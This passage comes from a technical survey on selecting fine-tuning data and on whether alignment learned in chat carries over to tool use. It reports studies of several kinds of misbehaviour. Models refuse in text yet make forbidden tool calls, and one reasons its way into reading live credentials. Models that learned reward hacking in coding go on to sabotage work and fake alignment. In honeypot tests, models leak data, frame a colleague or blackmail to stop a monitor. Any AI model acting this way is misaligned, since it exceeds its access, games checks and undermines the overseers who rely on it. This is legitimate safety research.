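The developer sets the drift budget ρ, while ε limits the size of the update. When both limits bind, the solution is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where α depends on ρ and ε. Suppose g has equal components in two directions, but the reference responses are 25 times as sensitive to one as to the other. If F has entries 25 and 1 for these directions and α is 1, the update goes 13 times as far in the less sensitive direction. With no limit on drift, the update follows −g, as in LESS.

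The algorithm adds examples one at a time so that their combined effect comes as close as possible to the ideal update, and it penalises errors more heavily in sensitive directions. The developer then fine-tunes on the resulting set instead of applying the update directly. The reference prompts don't need to come with responses, because the original model provides them.

Jung and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 models with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they selected 500 of 2,000 medical questions to improve accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam. The reference prompts came from TruthfulQA and from BBQ, a test of social bias. The table gives the percentage-point change in each score after fine-tuning.

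| Selection method | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| DSIR, which matches word patterns | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Prismatic, which seeks variety | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT lost the least on TruthfulQA but also gained the least on MedQA, a medical exam. This trade-off was hard to avoid because 77% of the candidate examples helped the target partly through directions that also affected the reference responses. In another experiment, on emotional-support dialogues, only 8% of the candidates had this overlap, and fine-tuning improved the reference scores. Random selection beat LESS on MedQA, so even selecting data for task performance doesn't always improve it.

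The drift limit guarantees that, for any set of undesirable responses, the average rise in their probability over the reference prompts is at most √(drift / 2). This guarantee is weak unless the drift is tiny. A drift of 0.02 allows a rise of 10 percentage points, and keeping the rise below 0.1 points requires a drift below 0.000002. The medical experiment used a drift budget of 1, which would allow a rise of about 71 points. Jung and colleagues treat the budget as a setting to tune.

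The study measured bias and truthfulness only on standard benchmarks, mostly the ones that supplied the reference prompts, so it doesn't show whether alignment survives a shift. It also warns that the method may underestimate drift if the reference set leaves out behaviours that matter. For the email assistant, the reference set would need mailbox tasks on which the original model already behaves well. If that model pays suspicious invoices, limiting drift will preserve that behaviour.

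### Matching whole distributions

Optimal transport compares whole sets of examples instead of scoring them one by one. Think of the training examples as piles of earth and the deployment examples as holes to fill, where moving earth costs its amount times the distance. The transport distance between the two sets is the lowest possible total cost:

OT = min Σ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ,

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from training example i to deployment example j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them.

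*Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* measures these distances between gradients. Every target example must receive its full share, but a pool example may supply any amount. With a standard smoothing term of strength ε, target example j draws on pool example i in proportion to exp(−Cᵢⱼ / ε). The method keeps the pool examples that supply the most in total. Suppose a thousand transcripts about moving a meeting are equally close to one target example, while a single invoice transcript is close to another. Each meeting transcript supplies about a thousandth of a share, while the invoice transcript supplies nearly a whole share and ranks far higher.

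The developer needs a sample of target examples that represents deployment fairly. Transport returns an answer even when the pool and the target examples don't overlap. If the pool has no invoice transcripts, transport matches the invoice example to the nearest transcripts, however far away they are. The developer should therefore check the transport distance for each target example as well as the final ranking.

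*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses transport to choose weights that bring the training data close to a safe set and keep it far from a harmful one:

minimise (1 − λ) · OT(weighted data, safe set) − λ · OT(weighted data, harmful set).

The developer supplies 50 trusted examples from the intended task and 5,000 harmful examples from a public collection. A frozen, safety-trained model turns every example into a vector. Starting from equal weights, the algorithm repeatedly solves both transport problems and adjusts the weights to lower the objective. It then keeps the 80% of examples with the largest weights and fine-tunes on them using those weights.

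In the experiments, harmful conversations made up a tenth of each 5,000-example training set. The table shows a judge model's scores for Llama 3.1 8B on one general dataset. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 and helpfulness up to 5.

| Selection | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Random | 0.360 | 3.753 |
| DSIR | 0.235 | 3.806 |
| Push away from harmful data only | 0.441 | 3.779 |
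| Pull towards safe data only | 0.224 | 3.780 |
| Push and pull | 0.197 | 3.895 |
| Push and pull, with general safe examples | 0.543 | 3.816 |

Most of the improvement comes from pulling towards trusted examples of the task. When the researchers replaced those examples with general safe ones, the model became more harmful than with no selection. The general examples came from BeaverTails, a collection of responses to mostly harmful requests, so they may have resembled the harmful conversations in subject even though their responses were safe.

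The harmfulness test used prompts from the same collection as the harmful training conversations, so it shows that the method can remove a known kind of contamination but does not test it under a real shift. A developer preparing a model to handle a mailbox may not know what kind of harm to guard against.

### Relevance to the task and relevance to the behaviour

An example is relevant to a task if it helps the model complete the task, and relevant to the intended behaviour if it shows the model what to do when that behaviour matters. For instance, transcripts of routine payments are relevant to the task of processing payments but not to the intended behaviour.

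Selecting data for relevance to the task can make a model behave worse if the relevant examples show worse behaviour than the rest. Most of the 300 tool transcripts show bad behaviour, so weighting the data to match deployment raises the share of bad examples from 5% to 43%. The weights don't affect a model that copies the rate of bad behaviour in each situation. But if carry-over from chat moves the model's rate in each situation 20% of the way towards the overall rate in the training data, it behaves as intended on 64.7% of deployment tasks without the weights and 57.2% with them.

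Harmless examples can weaken safety training in agentic settings too. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on benign demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them ordinary and harmful tasks of the same kind. The table shows rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
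|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

These models are small or old, but all completed more harmful tasks after training. Some of the increase comes from greater skill, since a model must be able to use a website to carry out a harmful task on it. Qwen refused more often after training, but Llama and Gemini refused much less often, so training also made those two more likely to comply with harmful requests.

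In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested models further from their training data with a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model an opportunity to do something clearly wrong in pursuit of a goal. The original Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs. After training on about 1,000 harmless tool-use transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did so in 15.5%. The rate was 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the transcripts for the same tasks, and 7.3% with a public tool-use dataset. Results on standard tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness worsened by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models Dixit compared on them, so these tests would not have shown which dataset caused more leaking. However, each leak rate comes from a single scenario, and the transcripts left out the reasoning that agents normally write between tool calls.

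A developer can select for the behaviour by choosing target examples that demonstrate it. In LESS, the gradient depends on the response as well as the situation, so a target example in which the assistant stops to ask favours different training data from one in which it pays. But if 95 of 100 target examples are routine payments and the developer averages all 100, the average will mostly reflect routine work. The developer can avoid this by putting the five difficult cases in their own subtask, because LESS scores each training example by the subtask it matches best. Xia and colleagues tested only knowledge and skills, so it is unclear whether five such cases are enough to select for caution.

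## Why matching training to deployment can still fail

Relevance filters and importance weights make the training data more like deployment data. Domain adaptation is the study of models trained in one setting and used in another, including when this matching is enough to keep errors low. Most of its results concern classifiers, which give each input one of a few labels. For the email assistant, the input might be a request and the label "carry it out" or "check first".

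### A bound on the deployment error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every predictor h in a chosen class satisfies

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + d/2 + λ,

apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. The distance d compares the inputs in the two settings. For any two predictors in the class, we can ask how often they disagree in training and how often in deployment, and d/2 is the largest gap between those two rates. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of training error and deployment error that any single predictor in the class can achieve.

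To prove the bound, let h\* be the predictor that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

In the example of ten thousand transcripts, tool tasks make up 4.3% of the quality-filtered set and 70% of deployment, so d/2 is at least 65.7% if the predictors can tell tool tasks from chat. The assistant that copies the rate of good responses in each situation errs on 5.2% of the training mix. Even if λ is zero, the bound guarantees only that this assistant errs on no more than about 71% of deployment tasks, while its actual error rate there is 42.8%. Matching the training mix to deployment instead reduces d to zero, but it raises the training error, which is also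 a term of the bound, to 48% because most of the tool transcripts are bad.

These figures count every unintended response as an error. But a developer often knows only how far the model departs from the demonstrations, and any difference between the demonstrated rule and the intended one then counts towards λ. Suppose 5% of requests in both settings ask what is in a manager's calendar. The demonstrators answer, but the hospital wants a refusal. Any predictor given only the request will be wrong on these requests in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 5%.

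The developer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. d/2 is roughly 1 minus the sum of the classifier's two error rates. If it misclassifies 5% of the inputs from each setting, d/2 is about 90%, and the bound is nearly useless. A language model can easily tell a chat from a mailbox, so for a class of predictors that rich, the bound will often be almost uninformative. Estimating λ requires labels from deployment.

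### When the available data cannot settle the matter

Under covariate shift, only the mix of situations changes, and the right response to each stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift doesn't remove the need for either a small d or a small λ. Without labelled deployment examples, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift if only one of the two is small. If both are small, the bound shows that this is enough even without covariate shift.

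One of their constructions places the inputs along a line and uses only odd-numbered positions in training and only even-numbered ones in deployment. Predictors that split the line at a single point can hardly distinguish the two settings, so d is small. Every training label is "check first". No position occurs in both settings, so covariate shift holds whether the right label at the even positions is "check first" or "carry it out". Whatever a learner predicts there, its error rates under these two possibilities sum to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

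This problem is more than a lack of overlap, because giving each deployment input a tiny probability in training would formally restore overlap but hardly help a learner with a limited sample. The paper also points out that assuming covariate shift tells us little when the same input rarely appears in both the training and deployment samples, as with long email threads.

The same paper gives two examples, one where weighting the data succeeds completely and one where it fails completely. We can restate them with invoices. Suppose the assistant can learn only a spending limit, paying invoices below it and checking those above. In the training transcripts, the demonstrators pay the smallest 70% of invoices, check the next 20%, and pay the largest 10%, perhaps because a manager had already approved those. In deployment, every invoice is as large as those in the top 10%.

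Without weights, the limit that best fits the transcripts is at the 70% mark, so the assistant checks every invoice in deployment. Weighting the transcripts to match deployment leaves only those with the largest invoices, and the assistant learns to pay all invoices of that size. If a manager has approved the deployment invoices too, weighting cuts the error rate from 100% to zero. If nobody has approved them, an unrecorded circumstance has changed, and weighting raises the error rate from zero to 100%. The developer can't tell from the transcripts and the unlabelled invoices whether to weight, because they are identical in both cases.

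These worst cases don't show that adaptation usually fails, since real rules seldom alternate between odd and even inputs. But they do mean that we can't conclude from a log of deployment requests alone, however large, that matching those requests was right.

### Matched features, opposite labels

A developer can train the model to represent inputs from the two settings in the same way, instead of choosing different examples. A common method trains a second network to predict which setting an input came from, while the main network learns features that make this prediction inaccurate. Judged by the bound, this seems like a good approach, since it lowers both d and the training error.

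*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample. Each input x is a number drawn uniformly from an interval. The feature z is x + 1 for training inputs and x − 1 for deployment inputs.

| Setting | Range of x | Label is 1 when | Range of z | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −1 to 0 | x > −1/2 | 0 to 1 | z > 1/2 |
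| Deployment | 1 to 2 | x < 3/2 | 0 to 1 | z < 1/2 |

Before the features are matched, a rule that gives label 1 only to x between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on every input in both training and deployment. After matching, z has the same distribution in both settings, but the labels are reversed. At each value of z, a predictor is right in one setting and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a predictor that is perfect in training is wrong on every deployment input. Matching the features reduced d to zero but raised λ from zero to 1.

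Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the correct labelling rules in the two settings. This difference is zero under covariate shift, but a labelling rule that stays the same for the original inputs can still change for the features computed from them.

Something similar could happen with email. Features that leave out who sent a request would make a chat and a mailbox look alike, even though the right response depends on the sender. Most relevance filters don't alter a model's features, but some compare transcripts using vectors from a model, and transcripts with similar vectors may still call for different responses.

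Matching features also causes errors when a label is correct more often in one setting than in the other. Suppose the assistant should check first on 5% of requests in training and 40% in deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, any predictor that uses only these features checks equally often in each. A predictor that checks on the correct 5% in training also checks on only 5% in deployment, so it errs on at least 35% of requests there. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, though in this example it guarantees only that the training and deployment error rates add up to at least about 7%.

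One experiment tested this idea on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, with the proportions of the digits differing between collections. As a network learned to match features across two of the collections, its accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations. It then declined gradually while accuracy on the training collection kept improving, so a developer watching only the training accuracy would have stopped too late.

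### What the benchmarks show

The theorems show that failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on data from several settings but none from the one where it will be deployed. Many specialised methods had reported improvements, but they had been tested with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model, since the developer can't pick the one that does best in deployment.

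Later results are somewhat better for the specialised methods. One DomainBed dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and a model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average PACS accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training. Three older methods that look for features or rules common to all the training settings score between 81.1% and 83.5%, while three more recent methods score between 85.2% and 86.4%.

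Even these modest gains may depend on the set-up. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a causal method improves average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks using features from a frozen network, but when the whole network was trained in one of the PACS tests, the method reached 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also reports that results on a benchmark of motion-sensor data vary substantially with the underlying network. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that methods that excel on synthetic shifts still leave large gaps on natural ones, such as those between collections of satellite images.

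The worst failures occur when a shortcut that worked in training points to the wrong answer in deployment. Coloured MNIST is a set of coloured digits, each with one of two labels. Colour agrees with the label most of the time in training but disagrees with it 90% of the time in the hardest test. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ordinary training reaches 21.1% accuracy on that test and the standard DomainBed methods reach between 20% and 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's method, which tries to remove the influence of colour, reaches 59.9%.

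Nearly all of these tests were on image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about language models. But the reasons for comparing any elaborate scheme with well-run ordinary training probably still apply to language models.

### Causes, effects and shortcuts

If shortcuts can reverse, it is tempting to let a model use only the causes of the label. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, a paper mainly about worst-case bounds, give an example in which this is safe but far from the best choice. There are two training settings and one deployment setting, and every variable is 0 or 1:

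Y = parity(C) ⊕ U

W = U ⊕ N

Z = Y with probability 0.9, and otherwise W.

Y is the label. C stands for ten causes of Y, and parity(C) is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. U is a hidden factor that equals 1 in 20% of cases in every setting. W is a noisy copy of U, and its noise N equals 1 in 1% of cases in one training setting, 2% in the other and 50% in deployment. The causes in C also become more common from one setting to the next. Z is an effect of Y, and the way it arises is the same in every setting.

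| Predictor | Wrong when | Training setting A | Training setting B | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity(C) ⊕ W | N = 1 | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| parity(C), causes only | U = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z, an effect | Z copies W, and W differs from Y | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

These rates follow from the equations; the paper's printed table differs slightly, with 1%, 4% and 49% for the predictor that uses W. That predictor does well in training because W reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly, but in deployment W is pure noise. The error rate differs by only one point between the two training settings, so comparing them would give the developer little warning.

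The causal predictor's error stays at 20%, and it can't fall lower because the predictor has no information about U. Z carries that information indirectly, through Y. Z copies W only 10% of the time, so predicting the label from Z gives an error of at most 10%, even if W always disagrees with the label.

Predicting a label from its effects is common. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. For the email assistant, suppose fraud causes the bank details on an invoice to differ from those on file. If they differ on 90% of fraudulent invoices and 1% of honest ones, an assistant that flags every mismatch will be wrong on between 1% and 10% of invoices, whatever share is fraudulent. A cause of fraud, such as a recent data breach at the supplier, might be much less informative.

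A mismatch would no longer be a reliable sign of fraud if fraudsters began breaking into suppliers' real accounts, because the way fraud produces a mismatch would have changed. Predictors that rely on causes can fail too. In the hospital, the request for a manager's calendar still determines the right response, but by a different rule. The risk to a predictor depends on which mechanisms can change, as recorded in a selection diagram, and how much damage such a change can do to it.

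In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate stable features from unstable ones in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT, a small model from 2018, to classify reviews as positive or negative, after adding website names that matched the labels 90% of the time. When the match fell to 10% in testing, the score for standard fine-tuning dropped from 91.4 to 37.8. Their method compares the features of the original and fine-tuned models, treats what they have in common as stable, and averages over the rest. It scored 49.2, and a version that used only the supposedly causal features scored 42.3.

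The score of 49.2 is a real improvement, but guessing would do about as well. Averaging the model's parameters during training requires no causal theory, yet it scored 47.4 and, in another experiment, beat the causal method under moderate shifts. The causal method also needs the original and fine-tuned models to differ in an informative way. When the researchers gave it two identical sets of features, it did no better than standard fine-tuning.

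### When prompt type and objective coincide

The way people collect preferences can create a shortcut in alignment data. In one part of a well-known public dataset, people ask for assistance and compare responses for helpfulness. In another, they try to provoke harmful behaviour and compare responses for harmlessness. The type of prompt therefore always predicts which criterion they use. A reward model trained on these data has no examples of requests for assistance judged for harmlessness, or of attempts to provoke harm judged for helpfulness.

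Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used an extended version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They varied the share of examples in which the prompt type matched the objective from 100% to 50%, always using 30,000 training examples. All their reward models received the objective as well as the text. The basic model treated the objective as one more input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective, and its training discouraged features that revealed which objective applied. The table shows accuracy on new pairs of responses, where guessing would score 50%.

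| Training examples in which type and objective match | Conflicting cases, basic | Conflicting cases, adversarial | Matching cases, basic | Matching cases, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |

When type and objective always matched in training, accuracy on conflicting cases stayed below 55%, and the adversarial design didn't help. The training data had no examples where the two differed (a failure of overlap), so changing the training method could not supply the missing information. When they differed in a tenth of the examples, the adversarial model gained more than 5 points on conflicting cases and lost nothing on matching ones. Removing the link between type and objective completely raised its accuracy on conflicting cases to 63.7%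 but lowered its accuracy on matching cases by about 2 points.

Matching training data to deployment can fail when rare cases matter most. Suppose type and objective usually match in deployment too. Based on the adversarial model's figures, the set with no conflicting examples gives better overall accuracy than the fully balanced set as long as conflicts make up less than about 17% of deployment cases. Yet alignment may matter most in those conflicts, for instance when a routine-looking request would cause harm. A developer who cares about them should include more conflicting examples than deployment contains, and the 90% row suggests that adding a few may lower accuracy only slightly.

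A partial association between two traits can also make a model less accurate when the traits conflict. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the right preference as a mix of one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They tested the reward models on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell by less than 2 points over the same range. The correlation in the full public dataset is 0.63, close to the 0.6 tested. A quality filter that links two traits, as in the example of thorough and cautious responses, could cause the same problem.

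These experiments measured reward models built on fixed features from Llama 3 8B. They didn't measure how an assistant trained with those reward models would behave, so it is hard to say how much the lost accuracy would affect its behaviour.

### Sharing a rule but not its inputs

So far, a difference between the settings has meant trouble. But in the digit example of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, described earlier, both settings use subtraction and only one input changes:

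training: Y = X₁ − X₂ + noise

deployment: Y = X₃ − X₂ + noise,

where all the variables are digits, the arithmetic wraps around at ten, and the noise is zero 91% of the time. If we consider the three digits together, the relation between inputs and label has changed, so the usual theory would discard the training data. Matching the distribution of the digits wouldn't help either, because it may be the same already. If the digits are independent and uniform, a predictor that has learned X₁ − X₂ is right 91% of the time in training and 10% in deployment.

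Modular transfer treats the rule and its inputs separately. A developer who knows which digits matter in each setting proceeds as follows:

1. Rename the relevant training digits, so that X₁ becomes "the number to subtract from" and X₂ becomes "the number to subtract".
2. Learn the label from these two roles, using the plentiful training data.
3. In deployment, put X₃ and X₂ into the same roles.

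This predictor is right 91% of the time in deployment without using any labelled deployment examples. A developer who doesn't know the roles can use such examples to pick the best of the 98 candidate predictors mentioned earlier. Three digits give 16 possible ordered selections (one with no digits, three with one, six with two and six with three). Pairing each training selection with each deployment selection of the same size gives 82 candidates, and the other 16 learn from deployment data alone.

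A few examples are enough because they are used only to choose among complete candidates. The right pairing succeeds on 91% of deployment examples, while most wrong ones succeed on 10% or 20%, so a few labels usually distinguish them. By contrast, learning subtraction from deployment data alone would require examples of a hundred different pairs of digits. In the neural network version, a weight between 0 and 1 blends the transferred rule with one learned only in deployment, so the model can use the deployment-only rule if nothing transfers.

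A small set of labelled mailbox tasks might be enough to transfer the rule "follow the entitled person" from chat to the mailbox, provided that the assistant had learned the rule separately from the input. The tasks would teach it that the entitled person is the verified owner of the account, not whoever wrote the latest message. No experiment with alignment data has tested this.

Ha and Chen reach a similar conclusion using a different approach, studying linear models in which the shift affects only a few directions among many features. The number of labelled deployment examples they need grows with the number of shifted directions, not the total number of features. When they don't know the kind of shift, they fine-tune from several starting points, each suited to a different kind, and use a small labelled set to choose among the results. This adds a penalty that grows only with the logarithm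 of the number of starting points. They also note that without deployment labels, there is no straightforward way to detect that feature matching has failed.

Labelled deployment examples can also be included in the training loss. If they receive a weight α and the original training data receive 1 − α, the theory of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues limits the difference between the weighted error and the deployment error to at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ). With the 65.7% distance from the filtered transcripts and λ at zero, the difference could be up to 33 points at α = 0.5, but less than 7 at α = 0.9. A high α makes the result depend on a few noisy examples, so the best value depends on the distance and the amount of data from each setting.

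The choice of examples to label matters as well as the number. If the rules "follow the latest message" and "follow the entitled person" conflict in 5% of mailbox tasks, a random sample of ten tasks has only a 40% chance of including at least one where they conflict. A developer who suspects the model could learn either rule can instead find or write ten tasks where the rules conflict, and label those.

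## Where chat-based alignment training did and did not reach tool use

An assistant that refuses harmful requests in chat may have learned to refuse them everywhere, or only in chat. To find out, some researchers give models the same request with and without tools. Others fine-tune models on written refusals and examine their tool calls, or teach models to cheat on coding tasks and test them in other settings.

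### Three possible causes of failure

Let R be the request, F the format (chat or tools) and Y whether the model behaves as intended. Moving the model from chat to tools puts a selection node on the format:

S → F → Y ← R

If the alignment data contain no examples with tools, overlap is missing, and nothing in the data rules out behaviour that depends on the format. The model may then behave well only in the chat format, so that F affects Y when the developer wanted it to have no effect. An experimenter can detect this by making the same request with and without tools. One failure can involve both problems, since missing overlap is a property of the data and dependence on the format is a property of the trained model.

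The mechanism may also have changed, with S pointing directly at Y, because the same words now call for a different response. A chat assistant asked to free up disk space can safely list the kinds of file people usually delete, but an assistant with access to the disk should find out which files matter before it deletes any. Carrying the chat behaviour over unchanged would then be a mistake.

### The same request with and without tools

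In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply, to change the format while keeping the intent the same. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required approval. The table compares the chat version with the ordinary tool version for five open models. The last column is calculated from the study's overall rates.

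| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, refusal carried over from chat to tool use only partly. The third column would contain only zeros if it had carried over perfectly, and the last two columns would match if chat behaviour didn't predict tool use at all. A refusal in chat halves the rate of unsafe calls for Llama but lowers it by only a sixth for Qwen. A low rate of unsafe calls isn't always a sign of good judgement. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

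In each model, Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activations that separates harmful from benign requests in chat. With tools present, the signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool. These results suggest that the models' safe behaviour is tied to the chat format, but that this explains only part of the failure.

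The wording of the prompts may explain some of the rest. The chat versions never mention tools, while the tool versions name particular ones. Yu and colleagues avoided this difference in their bank-transfer experiment by using identical prompts. In text, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the transfer rules. With tools, it broke them on 63% of ordinary requests and on 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B never broke the rules on ordinary requests, but broke them on 76% of the internal-adjustment requests. When the request described an emergency, Mistral broke the rules 18% of the time both with and without tools. The transfer limit was the same in every condition, so a change in the intended rule can't explain these results.

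A model can also refuse a request in its text but carry it out through tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) collected 17,420 runs from six models in February 2026 and scored each run's final text and tool calls separately. The table covers scenarios designed to make the model mishandle sensitive data.

| Model | No forbidden call | No forbidden call, with a safety reminder | Refused in text but made a forbidden call |
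|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% |

Much of Claude's lead comes from using tools less. It made no tool calls in 74% of these runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Depending on the model, only 11–24% of the runs with tool calls were free of forbidden ones. This range is narrow partly because, in four of the six domains, the test counts any call to a tool for sensitive data as forbidden.

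When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended in a written refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text after the last tool call, so in some of these runs the model may have looked at the data and then declined to share it. In its reasoning during one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to go along. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. Chats have no access controls, so chat examples can't teach a model whether to rely on them to check a user's permission.

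Both outcomes come from the same run, so this experiment doesn't vary the fine-tuning data and can't show whether good behaviour in chat carries over to tool use. But the results do mean that a developer who measures intended behaviour by reading the assistant's final message will overestimate how often it occurs.

### From written refusals to tool calls

Those studies tested finished models whose training data the researchers didn't control. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) changed the training. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant page to fetch. Before any extra training, the models called the tool on between 8% and 90% of these requests. In about a third of those calls, the model also wrote a refusal.

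The researchers then fine-tuned models to refuse the same kinds of request in plain text. This reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe that left benign tool use intact. Refusal training can therefore reduce harmful tool calls without any tool examples, at least when only the format is new. Some unsafe calls remained, and the result comes from a single training seed.

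Fewer tool calls don't always mean less harm. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67% of them, mostly using information from its training.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report more mixed results from broader alignment training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution whose rules include avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on questions with answers that followed them, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge. Afterwards the model cheated less on single-turn writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". But it cheated about as often as before on agentic coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

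Khursheed and colleagues trained three versions of the model with different reasons for the rules. On a test based on the blackmail scenarios described earlier, two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. When the researchers later rewarded cheating in coding environments, the models they tested learned to cheat there too, but still cheated less than the original on the writing tasks.

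"Never game an evaluation" applies equally to a thank-you note and a software project, so the intended rule is the same for both. The alignment examples were questions and answers, which suggests the problem was a lack of overlap between the training data and tool use. But a software project also takes many more steps and is much harder than a thank-you note, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of difficulty.

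### Models that learned to cheat

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat when its scoring has loopholes, such as tests that a program can pass without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments became misaligned much more broadly, sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to be aligned. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tests. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 models. After training on 10,000 harmless chat examples, the models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions but still gave many under a coding prompt.

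Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked for MacDiarmid's team: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. The success of diverse training fits the diagnosis of missing overlap.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They used reinforcement learning on programming problems with three loopholes. Models learned about the loopholes either from a prompt that also prohibited their use or from synthetic documents before the reinforcement learning. The next table gives misalignment rates for the most misaligned runs with the prompt and for all runs with synthetic documents that learned to cheat. In one agentic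 test, the model can fabricate evidence against a colleague to expand its own role. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it.

| Model | Source of the loopholes | General questions | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
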